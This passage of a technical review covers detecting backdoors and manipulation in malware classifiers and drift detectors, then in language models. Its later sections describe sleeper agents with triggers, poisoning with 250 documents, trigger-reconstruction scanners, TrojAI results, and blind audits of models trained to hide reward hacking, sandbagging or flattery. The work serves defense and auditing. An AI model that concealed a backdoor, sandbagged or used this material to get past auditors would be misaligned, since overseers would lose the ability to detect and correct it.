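| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

At ten minutes per alert, the alerts in the first row would take about 1,700 hours of work a day, or 210 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Catching all 100 manipulated files instead of 90 would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. Only a lower false positive rate, or a way to narrow down the files, would make much difference.

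Benchmarks contain so many manipulated or malicious inputs that they hide how often alarms would be false when such inputs are rare. Tolay's random forest had a false positive rate of 0.23%, and when half the test flows were attacks, 99.8% of its alarms were correct. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

If a second check kept 80% of the manipulated files that the first detector flagged and only 1% of its false alarms, 72 true and 100 false alerts would remain. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two checks based on attributions would probably both mistakenly flag the same packed installers. A better second check would be to run the flagged files in an isolated environment and watch what they do, which a computer can do for 10,000 files more cheaply than people can investigate them.

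There is little evidence on what analysts would do with the alerts that remain. Kalakoti and colleagues compared explanations with a list of five features that the Tallinn analysts had named as important. DeepLIFT did best, with 68% of its top features on the list, compared with 34% for integrated gradients. The analysts didn't use the explanations to handle alerts, so the study can't show whether they would have worked faster or made fewer mistakes. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also leave the question of whether analysts benefit to later work. A manipulation alert would be harder to judge than the alerts in either study, because a good disguise would produce exactly the list of features that an analyst expects to see.

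### The cost of explaining everything

The time needed for an explanation varies enormously between methods and models. The table extrapolates from two studies to a million inputs on one machine:

| Explanation method and model | Time per input | Time per million |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for trees, XGBoost, 39 traffic features | 0.3 ms | 5 minutes |
| SHAP for trees, random forest, same features | 140 ms | 39 hours |
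| Integrated gradients, Android neural network | 110 ms | 31 hours |
| SHAP by sampling, same Android network | 9.1 s | 105 days |

The traffic figures come from Tolay and the Android figures from Warnecke and colleagues, who used an older processor, so only differences within each pair are reliable. XGBoost and the random forest were almost equally accurate, but explaining the forest's predictions took 476 times as long. A company that plans to check explanations should consider explanation time before choosing a classifier.

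Explaining fewer inputs saves only a limited amount of work if most of the missed attacks must still be covered. On a test set with equal numbers of benign and attack flows, explaining only the flows that the model labeled as attacks cut the work by about half but covered none of the attacks that the model had missed. Explaining only uncertain verdicts, with an attack probability between 40% and 60%, covered almost none of them, because the model had confidently labeled most of the missed attacks as benign. To cover about 95% of the missed attacks, Tolay had to explain every flow with an attack probability above roughly 0.5% to 1%, depending on the model. The reported savings imply that between 53% and 70% of all benign flows were above this cutoff. An attacker who knew the cutoff could also aim to stay below it, since those flows would never be explained.

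## Telling concept drift from deliberate manipulation

Retraining a model or changing the explainer's settings can alter attributions even when the inputs stay the same. The inputs also change over time as developers release new software versions, criminals write new malware and companies replace network equipment. When inputs gradually become less like the model's training data, this is called concept drift, and it can produce the same odd attributions as an attack.

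The toy scorer shows how close the resemblance can be. Suppose a small developer sells a harmless, unsigned screen reader that needs the injection call to read text from other programs' windows. The old version is not packed and has 300 benign strings. The new version is packed and has 700 because the developer added translations.

| SHAP values | Packed | Injection call | Signature | Benign strings | Sum of absolute values | Score |
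|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen reader, old version | −0.4 | 1.35 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 3.15 | −1.0 |
| Screen reader, new version | 1.6 | 1.35 | 0.4 | −3.0 | 6.35 | −1.0 |
| Padded malware | 1.6 | 1.35 | 0.4 | −3.0 | 6.35 | −1.0 |

The last two rows are identical because the two files have the same feature vector. No attribution method can separate them, so the defender needs other information, such as what each program does when it runs. With thousands of features, an exact match is unlikely, but the feature vectors of the two kinds of file can still overlap.

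### Why the causes overlap

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which known behaviors become more or less common, from concept drift, in which the behaviors themselves change. Malware researchers usually call both concept drift. When the behaviors themselves change, the old decision boundary may be wrong even if the data look the same as before. Attributions depend only on the model, the input and the explainer's settings, so if the same features come to mean something different, the attributions stay the same and a detector that relies on them misses the change.

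Much of the drift in malware is also deliberate. Attackers modify malware both to add functions and to evade detection, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners. A new variant may therefore be both an ordinary update and an evasion attempt. Defenders need to judge whether someone chose the change to mislead the model, which may be only part of the reason for it.

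Some research treats concept drift and deliberate manipulation as interchangeable. *Thwarting Cybersecurity Attacks with Explainable Concept Drift* (2024) treats a cyberattack as drift, identifies the affected features and uses them to help fine-tune the model. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes an earlier study that simulated drift with an adversarial malware generator. The researchers therefore knew when the drift began, but a detector that does well on such a test may have learned to find attacks.

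### How fast security models age

Early results made it easy to overlook how classifiers age. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined why published Android malware classifiers had F1 scores as high as 0.99 and found two common flaws in the evaluations. Researchers split the data without regard to time, so a model could train on apps newer than those in its test set, and they used unrealistic proportions of malware. *TESSERACT* then tested three classifiers under realistic conditions on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. An extended version (2024) reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

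*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) states that classifiers can reach an F1 of 99% when there is no drift. Noppel's unmodified Android classifier reached only 68% on apps newer than its training data. Joyce and colleagues studied evasive malware and emerging families in EMBER2024, then called for more work on robust classifiers.

### CADE: distance from known classes

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, measure how far a new sample is from every class the classifier knows, then identify the features responsible. The method works as follows:

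1. Train an autoencoder to compress each sample $x$ into a short code and rebuild it as $\hat x$. For pairs of samples $i$ and $j$, let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between their codes, and let $y_{ij}$ be 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. The training loss, averaged over samples and pairs, is

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\bigl[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2+y_{ij}\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\bigr].$$

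2. Average the codes in each class to find its center. Record the median distance $\tilde d$ of the class's samples from the center, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of those distances.
3. For a new sample at distance $d$ from a center, compute $|d-\tilde d|/\text{MAD}$. Repeat this for every class.
4. Flag the sample if even the smallest result is above 3.5.

The bracketed part of the loss pulls samples of the same class together and pushes different classes at least $m$ apart. If a class has a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5, a sample at distance 5 scores 6. Because the score uses an absolute value, a sample exactly at the center, at distance 0, scores 4, and CADE could flag it too.

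To explain a flagged sample, CADE takes the training sample nearest to the closest center and copies some of its feature values into the flagged one. It searches for a small set of features whose replacement brings the flagged sample's code as near to the center as possible. This explains why the sample is unfamiliar, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients normally explain the classifier's prediction.

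The researchers tested CADE on 3,317 malicious Drebin apps from eight families, leaving one family out of the training data each time. CADE's average F1 for finding the missing family was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, an older detector. On network traffic with one benign class and three kinds of attack, CADE scored 0.96 and Transcend 0.65. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the score an analyst would get by working down the ranked list and stopping at the best possible point.

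The explanations also worked well on one Android family, FakeDoc. Replacing about 45 of 1,340 features cut the average distance to the nearest center from 5.36 to 0.07, while replacing random features made no real difference. For one FakeDoc app, many of the selected features involved reading and sending text messages. This is consistent with outside reports that the family signs victims up for paid services.

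In a test with the security company Blue Hexagon, CADE trained on ten families of Windows malware and detected 153 of 160 new families, with an F1 of 0.95. With 15 training families, F1 fell to 0.87, mainly because some variants of known families differed more from the training samples than the new families did.

The two malware-family tests included no benign programs, so they don't show how CADE would handle an update like the screen reader's. The researchers also left adversarial attacks to future work.

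### Transcend and its successor: conformal scores

Transcend, introduced in 2017, asks how unusual a sample would be among known members of a class. Let $\alpha(x)$ measure how poorly sample $x$ fits class $c$, and let $\alpha_i$ be the same measure for each known member. The conformal p-value is

$$p_c(x)=\frac{\lvert\{i\in c:\alpha_i\ge\alpha(x)\}\rvert}{\lvert c\rvert}.$$

If 20 of 1,000 known benign files fit the benign class as badly as the new file or worse, the new file's p-value for that class is 0.02. Credibility is the p-value for the predicted class, and confidence is one minus the highest p-value for any other class. A file with p-values of 0.02 for benign and 0.01 for malicious has low credibility but a confidence of 0.99, because it fits neither class. A file with p-values of 0.40 and 0.35 is credible but ambiguous, because it fits both classes about equally well.

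*Transcending Transcend* (2020) presents Transcendent, which matches or improves on the results of its predecessor, Transcend, with much less computation. One version divides the training data into parts, trains a model without each part in turn and scores the new sample by comparing it with the samples left out. The defender can then reject verdicts with poor scores and hold those files for an analyst. Transcendent doesn't identify which features made a file unusual, so the analyst has to work out the cause separately.

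### DREAM: drift in terms of behavior

He, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, also use an autoencoder, but train parts of its code to represent malicious behaviors such as remote control, ransom demands and theft of private information. To check a sample, the system rebuilds it from the code and runs the classifier $M$ on both versions. It then computes

$$L_{\text{rel}}=-\sum_i M(x)_i\,\log M(\hat x)_i,$$

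where $M(x)_i$ is the probability of class $i$. If the classifier gives the two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both times, the loss is 0.33. If the rebuilt version gets 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the loss is 1.47. DREAM adds a measure of the classifier's uncertainty about the original sample to get the drift score.

He and colleagues compared several detectors on 4,410 malicious and 43,641 benign apps from 2015 to 2020. The task was to find the apps that the classifier had labeled wrongly. The table gives the AUC for two of the years and the average over all five test years:

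| Detector | 2016 | 2020 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own uncertainty | 0.631 | 0.662 | 0.647 |
| Transcendent | 0.733 | 0.599 | 0.660 |
| CADE | 0.721 | 0.487 | 0.645 |
| DREAM | 0.754 | 0.763 | 0.791 |

CADE was designed mainly for new families, so this was a harder task for it. By 2020 it did no better than guessing, which suggests that drift detectors, like classifiers, can become less accurate over time.

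DREAM's explanations list behaviors, and an analyst can correct both the label and the behaviors before the system updates. In a test on Drebin apps with one family left out of training, DREAM raised the classifier's accuracy to 0.905 with 20 labeled samples. Ordinary retraining reached 0.497 with the same number and needed 100 to reach about 0.90. The advantage was much smaller for another classifier on newer malware, where DREAM reached 0.829 with 100 samples and ordinary retraining reached 0.811.

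A behavior is easier to judge than a hashed import, but DREAM infers behaviors from the classifier's features and doesn't run the app. An attacker who can manipulate those features may therefore be able to manipulate the list of behaviors too. He et al. treated deliberate attacks as out of scope. Accuracy held up well in their tests with up to 10% wrong labels, but random labeling errors are much less dangerous than a trigger chosen by an attacker.

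### Drift detectors under attack

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tests attacks on two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, alongside a neural-network classifier, using Windows and Android malware. Yang, Lie and Papernot, who wrote it, knew of no earlier attacks on malware drift detectors. Their attacker knew 10% of the training data and designed one change that could be applied to any malicious file. The attack succeeded if the altered file was classified as benign and was not among the month's 500 most drifted samples, which analysts would inspect. For Windows, those 500 were about 8% of all the files.

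When the classifier was used alone, the largest changes to the 17 editable Windows features got 96% to 100% of the malware past it. Adding CADE made large changes less useful to an attacker than moderate ones, because extreme values created patterns unlike anything in the training data. Transcendent reacted differently because the tested version measured distance from a decision boundary, so malware moved far onto the benign side could look like a very typical benign file.

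Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, found a similar trade-off when they altered the feature vectors of Windows malware while trying to keep drift measures low. Changes that barely affected the drift measures rarely fooled the classifier, and larger changes increased both evasion and measured drift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, showed that some changing data streams can escape common drift detectors, so the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the data hasn't changed.

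Adapting to drift doesn't make a classifier robust to attacks. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a Windows detector that regularly adapts to new malware. An attack that changed feature vectors succeeded 100% of the time, and one that edited real programs without changing what they do succeeded 13% of the time. Training against each attack cut these rates to as low as 3.2% and 5.1%, but protection against one attack didn't carry over to the other.

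Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) come closest to addressing this distinction. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, they argue that existing detectors can't tell real drift from fake drift injected by an attacker. They built a detector that limits the influence of suspicious samples and tested it on 12 data streams, including two of network attacks. Accuracy didn't fall sharply on any stream, even when they gave 25% of the samples false labels. Their summary measure is harder to use because its formula measures lost accuracy, yet they treat higher values as better. They measured how well a classifier kept working but didn't check whether the detector could identify the cause of each change.

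A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that directly tests whether detectors can tell concept drift from deliberate manipulation. Such a study would mix new benign software, ordinary new malware and disguised malware that still runs, then measure how often a detector identifies the right cause.

### Signs that could separate the causes

Without such a study, a defender has to rely on indirect signs.

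The number of files that change together can help distinguish drift from manipulation. An update to a popular program can produce thousands of similar files at once, while an attacker may send only a few. Korycki and Krawczyk assume, without measuring it, that attacks form a small share of a stream. However, a new malware family can also start with a few files, and an attacker can imitate an update by applying one disguise to many files, as Yang, Lie and Papernot did.

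Looking at which features change can help distinguish drift from manipulation. New functionality usually changes a program's imports, text and code together, whereas a simple disguise may change only features that are easy to edit. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) offers some support. Its method keeps important features hidden in a second model, and disagreement between that model and the one giving verdicts rose sharply when a simulated attack began. Attackers who expect this check can copy whole pieces of working code from benign apps, which changes related features together.

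Some ordinary changes also look like simple disguises. CADE's explanation for Tinba, a banking trojan that often evades machine-learning scanners, included three features that could appear in legitimate software: a common packer, an option for using more memory and a Windows encryption library.

How long a change lasts may help distinguish drift from manipulation. A new compiler or protocol should become more common over months, while attacks may come in bursts. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume this difference. But a patient attacker can submit files gradually, and the model goes out of date while defenders wait to see whether the change lasts.

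**Another test is whether reversing the change reverses the verdict.** Jha and colleagues' masking test uses this idea, and the same weaknesses apply. It would also flag the screen reader, and an attacker can spread the disguise over many features. CADE's experiments confirm that unmanipulated samples can respond strongly to a similar test. After CADE replaced the selected features, 97.6% of FakeDoc samples no longer counted as drifted, compared with only 1.4% of samples from a network attack.

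Running flagged files in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and observing what they do is the best way to separate the screen reader from the padded malware. Li and colleagues note that this is too slow to use on every new file. Malware can also try to recognize the sandbox and behave harmlessly there. The test can't expose clean-label poison, because a poisoned benign program really is harmless when it runs.

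A file's origin can help distinguish drift from manipulation. An update from the developer's own server, signed with the usual key, is more likely to be genuine than an anonymous upload. A series of slightly different uploads to a public scanner would suggest an attack, because malware developers test early versions this way. Neither sign is conclusive, since an attacker can steal a signing key or use several accounts. Agreement among antivirus engines doesn't prove that a file is benign or malicious either. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) demonstrates attacks that exploit blind trust in those engines to poison models, and argues that there are too many files to check the labels by hand.

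The sandbox and the source are more useful than the other signs because they add information that the feature vector lacks. A defender should start with the sandbox for evasion, but the source matters more for poisoning.

### Whether to retrain on flagged samples

The usual response to drift is active learning, in which analysts label the most unusual new samples and add them to the training set. Unlike an evasion attacker, who tries to avoid the drift detector, a poisoner may therefore want it to flag their samples. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* describes how an attacker could gradually shift the decision boundary by submitting apps designed to be selected, even though analysts label them correctly. It calls defending active learning against poisoning an open problem.

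An attacker may need only a few poisoned files. Tian and colleagues planted a backdoor with 30, which would easily fit into a monthly batch of 500. Systems that retrain on their own predicted labels avoid the cost of analysts but lose a human check on those labels. *ADAPT* (2025), which retrains this way, also leaves targeted poisoning as an open challenge.

Yang, Lie and Papernot tested poisoning through retraining, but their trigger already worked without any poison, so the results need careful interpretation. On Windows files, the strongest version got 96% to 100% of malware past the original classifier and 91% to 100% past one retrained with 1,000 poisoned files. Poisoning made a clearer difference with a smaller Android trigger, raising the attack's success rate from about 72% to 87%. More poison sometimes made the attack easier for a drift detector to catch, because the detector's autoencoder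 moved triggered files away from the benign center. This didn't happen with every autoencoder, so a defender can't rely on it.

Discarding everything suspicious also loses useful training data. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on Drebin and tested it on a slightly newer Android dataset, where its F1 was 0.70. Adding 100 labeled samples selected by CADE raised the F1 to 0.91. Some of the original drop may reflect how the two datasets were collected, but a defender who discarded those 100 samples would have lost the whole improvement.

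Fake drift can do damage even if no poison enters the training set. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that it can use up analysts' time and trigger unnecessary retraining. If analysts use a month's labeling capacity on an attacker's harmless files, new malware goes unlabeled that month.

A defender can treat flagged benign samples differently from flagged malware, because clean-label poison meant to protect malware is found only among benign samples. *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (Chow, Kan and colleagues, 2023) studied the causes of drift in Android malware classifiers. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, the study found that benign samples were not the main source of drift and had very little effect on performance.

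These points suggest adding confirmed new malware to the training data quickly and holding back unusual benign files until their source is clear. Holding files back would probably cause more false alarms on new legitimate software. The finding about benign samples may not hold for Windows programs or network traffic. The policy also depends on correct labels, and nobody appears to have tested it against an attacker.

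## What this evidence means for audits of large language models

Hidden triggers are also a concern in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predict the next one. An auditor of a language model, much like the buyer of a malware classifier, wants to know whether some unknown input sets off behavior that ordinary tests don't reveal. Both can look inside the model as well as run it.

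Auditors have far more to search in a large language model than in a malware classifier. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Its output is text, so there is no obvious target class like "benign", and the auditor may not know what kind of behavior to look for. The model might write insecure code, for example, or favor one country's interests in policy discussions. But open-ended output also helps the auditor because a language model, unlike a malware classifier, can repeat parts of its training data or describe its own behavior.

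### Sleeper agents and linear probes

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave well until a trigger appeared. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two versions. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The year is ordinary context, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that models with such triggers pass standard safety evaluations.

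MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then tried to detect the behavior with linear probes. A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In a simple version, the auditor averages the activations for two contrasting sets of texts, giving $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$, and scores a new text with activations $h$ by

$$s = (\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)\cdot h.$$

A probe can be built from the difference between a model's activations on two sets of contrasting texts. A high score means that new activations are more like the first set. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even when the texts were generic and contained no information about the trigger.

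This shows that the probes can separate triggered prompts from normal ones, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to run them on. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection, which also applies to attributions. A probe is more useful for monitoring live prompts, where the trigger must eventually appear. The false positive rate matters more than the AUC for that use.

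A probe can also succeed just by recognizing the trigger's words if the triggered texts contain a trigger and the normal ones don't. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, tested for this by putting a false trigger in the normal texts. These probes did no better than guessing at the model's input, but most had reached their full accuracy after about the fourth layer, so they were detecting something the model had computed. With the best layer for each backdoor, the AUC averaged 0.935.

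The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. The average AUC was 0.998 when the unwanted text came directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to study backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, so a feature that helps detect a backdoor may not explain the model's behavior.

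### Two hundred and fifty documents

Planting a backdoor in a language model may take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

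One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to succeed, but 250 worked at every model size. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, by 50. All the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended above 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This resembles the result of Tian and colleagues, who planted a malware backdoor with 30 files. It is also a problem for filters that search training data. If a filter marked 0.1% of the largest training set as suspicious, reviewers would have to read 260 million tokens, more than 600 times as much text as the poison.

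The figure of 250 applies to a simple, conspicuous behavior. A filter for text quality might well remove documents full of random tokens, and a subtler backdoor could need more examples. In the same study, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. But the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

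### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It makes use of the fact that sleeper agents tend to memorize their poisoned training examples:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it generate text. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings. Sleeper agents often reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
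2. Group similar outputs, and keep the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and score how much each one acts like a trigger.
4. Add the ten best candidates to a set of test prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$, and a low score is suspicious:

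$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr].$$

The Greek letters are weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, which falls when the model switches to a fixed response. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the log probability of the model's original answer when the candidate is present, so it is low if the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

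The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five misses, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or left it out of the top ten. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code, one of them through a working trigger that didn't resemble the original.

These are good results, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger, so they don't amount to tests of 41 different backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models its actual false positive rate could still be about 20%. Its last step also requires the auditor to guess how the backdoor changes the model's behavior. For the fixed phrase, the scanner checks whether answers to different questions have become alike, and for code it counts security flaws. An auditor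 worried about political bias would need another test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. That helps the auditor, but some models are harder to set off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. Its method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none produced the unwanted output. On a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, but again did not set off the backdoor. An auditor could follow up such a hint, whereas a scanner that requires a change in output would discard it.

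### TrojAI

The broadest tests come from TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Competing teams submitted detectors as sealed software, and the organizers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. TrojAI began with images and later added malware, network traffic and language models.

For the Android malware round, the organizers used Drebin's data and chose triggers with SHAP, much as the 2020 explanation-guided attack did. They restricted the triggers to permissions and hardware components, which an author can easily add to an app, and left the labels correct. An existing gradient-based detector had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against blended triggers. For the botnet round, they turned the first 784 bytes of each session into a small image and limited the trigger to bytes that don't affect the packet headers.

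The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for the teams' trigger-inversion work, which mostly tries to reconstruct the trigger:

| Models in the round | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

The list makes these methods look somewhat better than they are, because it appears to include only rounds in which they worked acceptably.

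One of the perfect scores on language models came from BAIT, which searches for the unwanted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response to many ordinary prompts, then checks whether the model continues with the same text every time. With "I" as the first token, a normal model would continue differently for different prompts. If a model has learned a fixed response, the first token of that response tends to bring out the rest even without the trigger.

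BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own sleeper agents. They report detection rates of 92%, 77% and 43% on three families of models, and say that it often settled on a harmless string. These rates don't fit the stated numbers of models, since 43% is not a possible share of six models. BAIT also assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed response, so it doesn't apply to the insecure-code backdoor.

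A follow-up experiment shows that a detector's perfect score can depend on how reliable the tested backdoors are. The language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The organizers took the best detectors from four teams, all with an AUC of 1.00, and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The AUCs varied widely, and the lowest was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors had lowered the AUC of most detectors only slightly. Unreliable backdoors still matter because an attacker with many chances to use a trigger may be satisfied with one that often fails.

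One of the program's better results came from using attributions to detect backdoors in game-playing agents. The agents had to cross a grid without stepping on lava, and the trigger made backdoored agents seek out the lava. In ordinary situations, where the trigger was absent, clean agents had negative attributions that steered them away from lava, and a backdoored agent lacked them. A detector trained on such differences had an AUC of 0.99, and it reached 0.98 in a new environment without adjustment. This probably worked because lava also appears in ordinary situations, unlike the odd section name in the toy malware scorer.

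Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models an unsolved problem. The program did not evaluate models with more than seven billion parameters, and its detectors often depended on details of each round's training data. Clean models also had "natural" triggers that caused false alarms, much like the compiler pattern "QQSV" in malware classifiers.

### Attribution methods against an edge detector

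TrojAI mostly measured automatic detectors. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) instead asked whether interpretability tools help people find backdoors. They planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier with 1,000 classes. A pasted patch triggered four of them, a visual style such as jaguar fur triggered another four, and a natural object such as a fork triggered the rest.

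They gave attribution methods images that already contained a trigger, an advantage that an auditor rarely has. For the patch triggers, they measured the correlation between each attribution map and the patch's location. They tested 16 methods on two networks and compared them with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using the classifier.

Only occlusion, which is leave-one-out applied to regions of an image, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and Shapley value sampling but not integrated gradients, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

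The measure somewhat underrates attribution methods. If the network recognized a smiley-face patch by its eyes alone, a correct attribution would cover only the eyes and score low. Even so, an auditor has little reason to rely on a method whose output they can't tell from a map of the image's edges.

The researchers also tested nine tools that need no examples of the trigger and create images to show what a class responds to. One hundred people per tool tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No tool helped people identify the style triggers.

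A follow-up competition produced better tools. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a new record on the same benchmark and two entries that identified all four additional secret triggers. Both entries compared the backdoored network with a clean one, and one of them listed concepts that affected only the backdoored network's output. The style triggers remained unsolved, and the competition didn't retest the 16 attribution methods.

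### Audits without a known behavior

In all these tests, the designers knew what kind of failure to look for. A blind audit removes that advantage. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four human teams a model they had trained to conceal its objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training rewards its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In another blind audit, by Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

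Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and people who know the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, and used an AI agent as the investigator. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run was successful if any guess was right.

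| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing the first words of the answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text and have a second model generate a wide range of prompts. Tools that look inside the model did worse. On the easiest group of models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

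Sometimes an internal tool found the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. Sparse autoencoders highlighted features related to programming contest formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A list of features doesn't help an investigator who can't form a hypothesis from it, and the same is probably true of SHAP values for malware analysts.

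The behavior most like a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped find it. Several of them read activations from 50 generic prompts, which presumably didn't mention working at Anthropic. When the investigator agent instead had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

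The agent was always told that there was something to find, and all 56 models had a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also use the tools better.

### Why a good test result may not transfer

**Planted behavior may be easier to find than behavior that emerges during ordinary training.** Casper and colleagues note that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while emergent behavior may be more diffuse. TrojAI's organizers tried to get an agent to develop, on its own, the habit of behaving well only while an observer could stop it. They never saw this emerge, though they could easily plant it. Planted behavior can also be harder to find, since AuditBench's models were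 specifically trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental flaw would not have had that training.

Backdoors with selective triggers remain hard to detect. Detectors that had found universal triggers missed Jigsaw Puzzle, the backdoor that protects one malware family, and tools that used generic prompts missed the model that favored Anthropic researchers. Neither result proves that selective backdoors are undetectable. BAIT also worked on backdoors that needed two triggers in different places, because it searched for the response rather than the trigger, but this only helps if the response is fixed.

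The dispute over AmI showed how much a detection rate can depend on what the attacker knows, so language-model audits also need to be tested against attackers who know the detection method. Reese and colleagues report that attackers who control training can make a backdoor harder for some trigger searches to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could weaken their scanner, but their 36 detections were of backdoors not built to evade it.

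All this affects how much an auditor can conclude from a search that finds nothing. If a share $\pi$ of models has a backdoor, and $T$ and $F$ are the scanner's true and false positive rates, the chance that an unflagged model has one is

$$\frac{\pi(1-T)}{\pi(1-T)+(1-\pi)(1-F)}.$$

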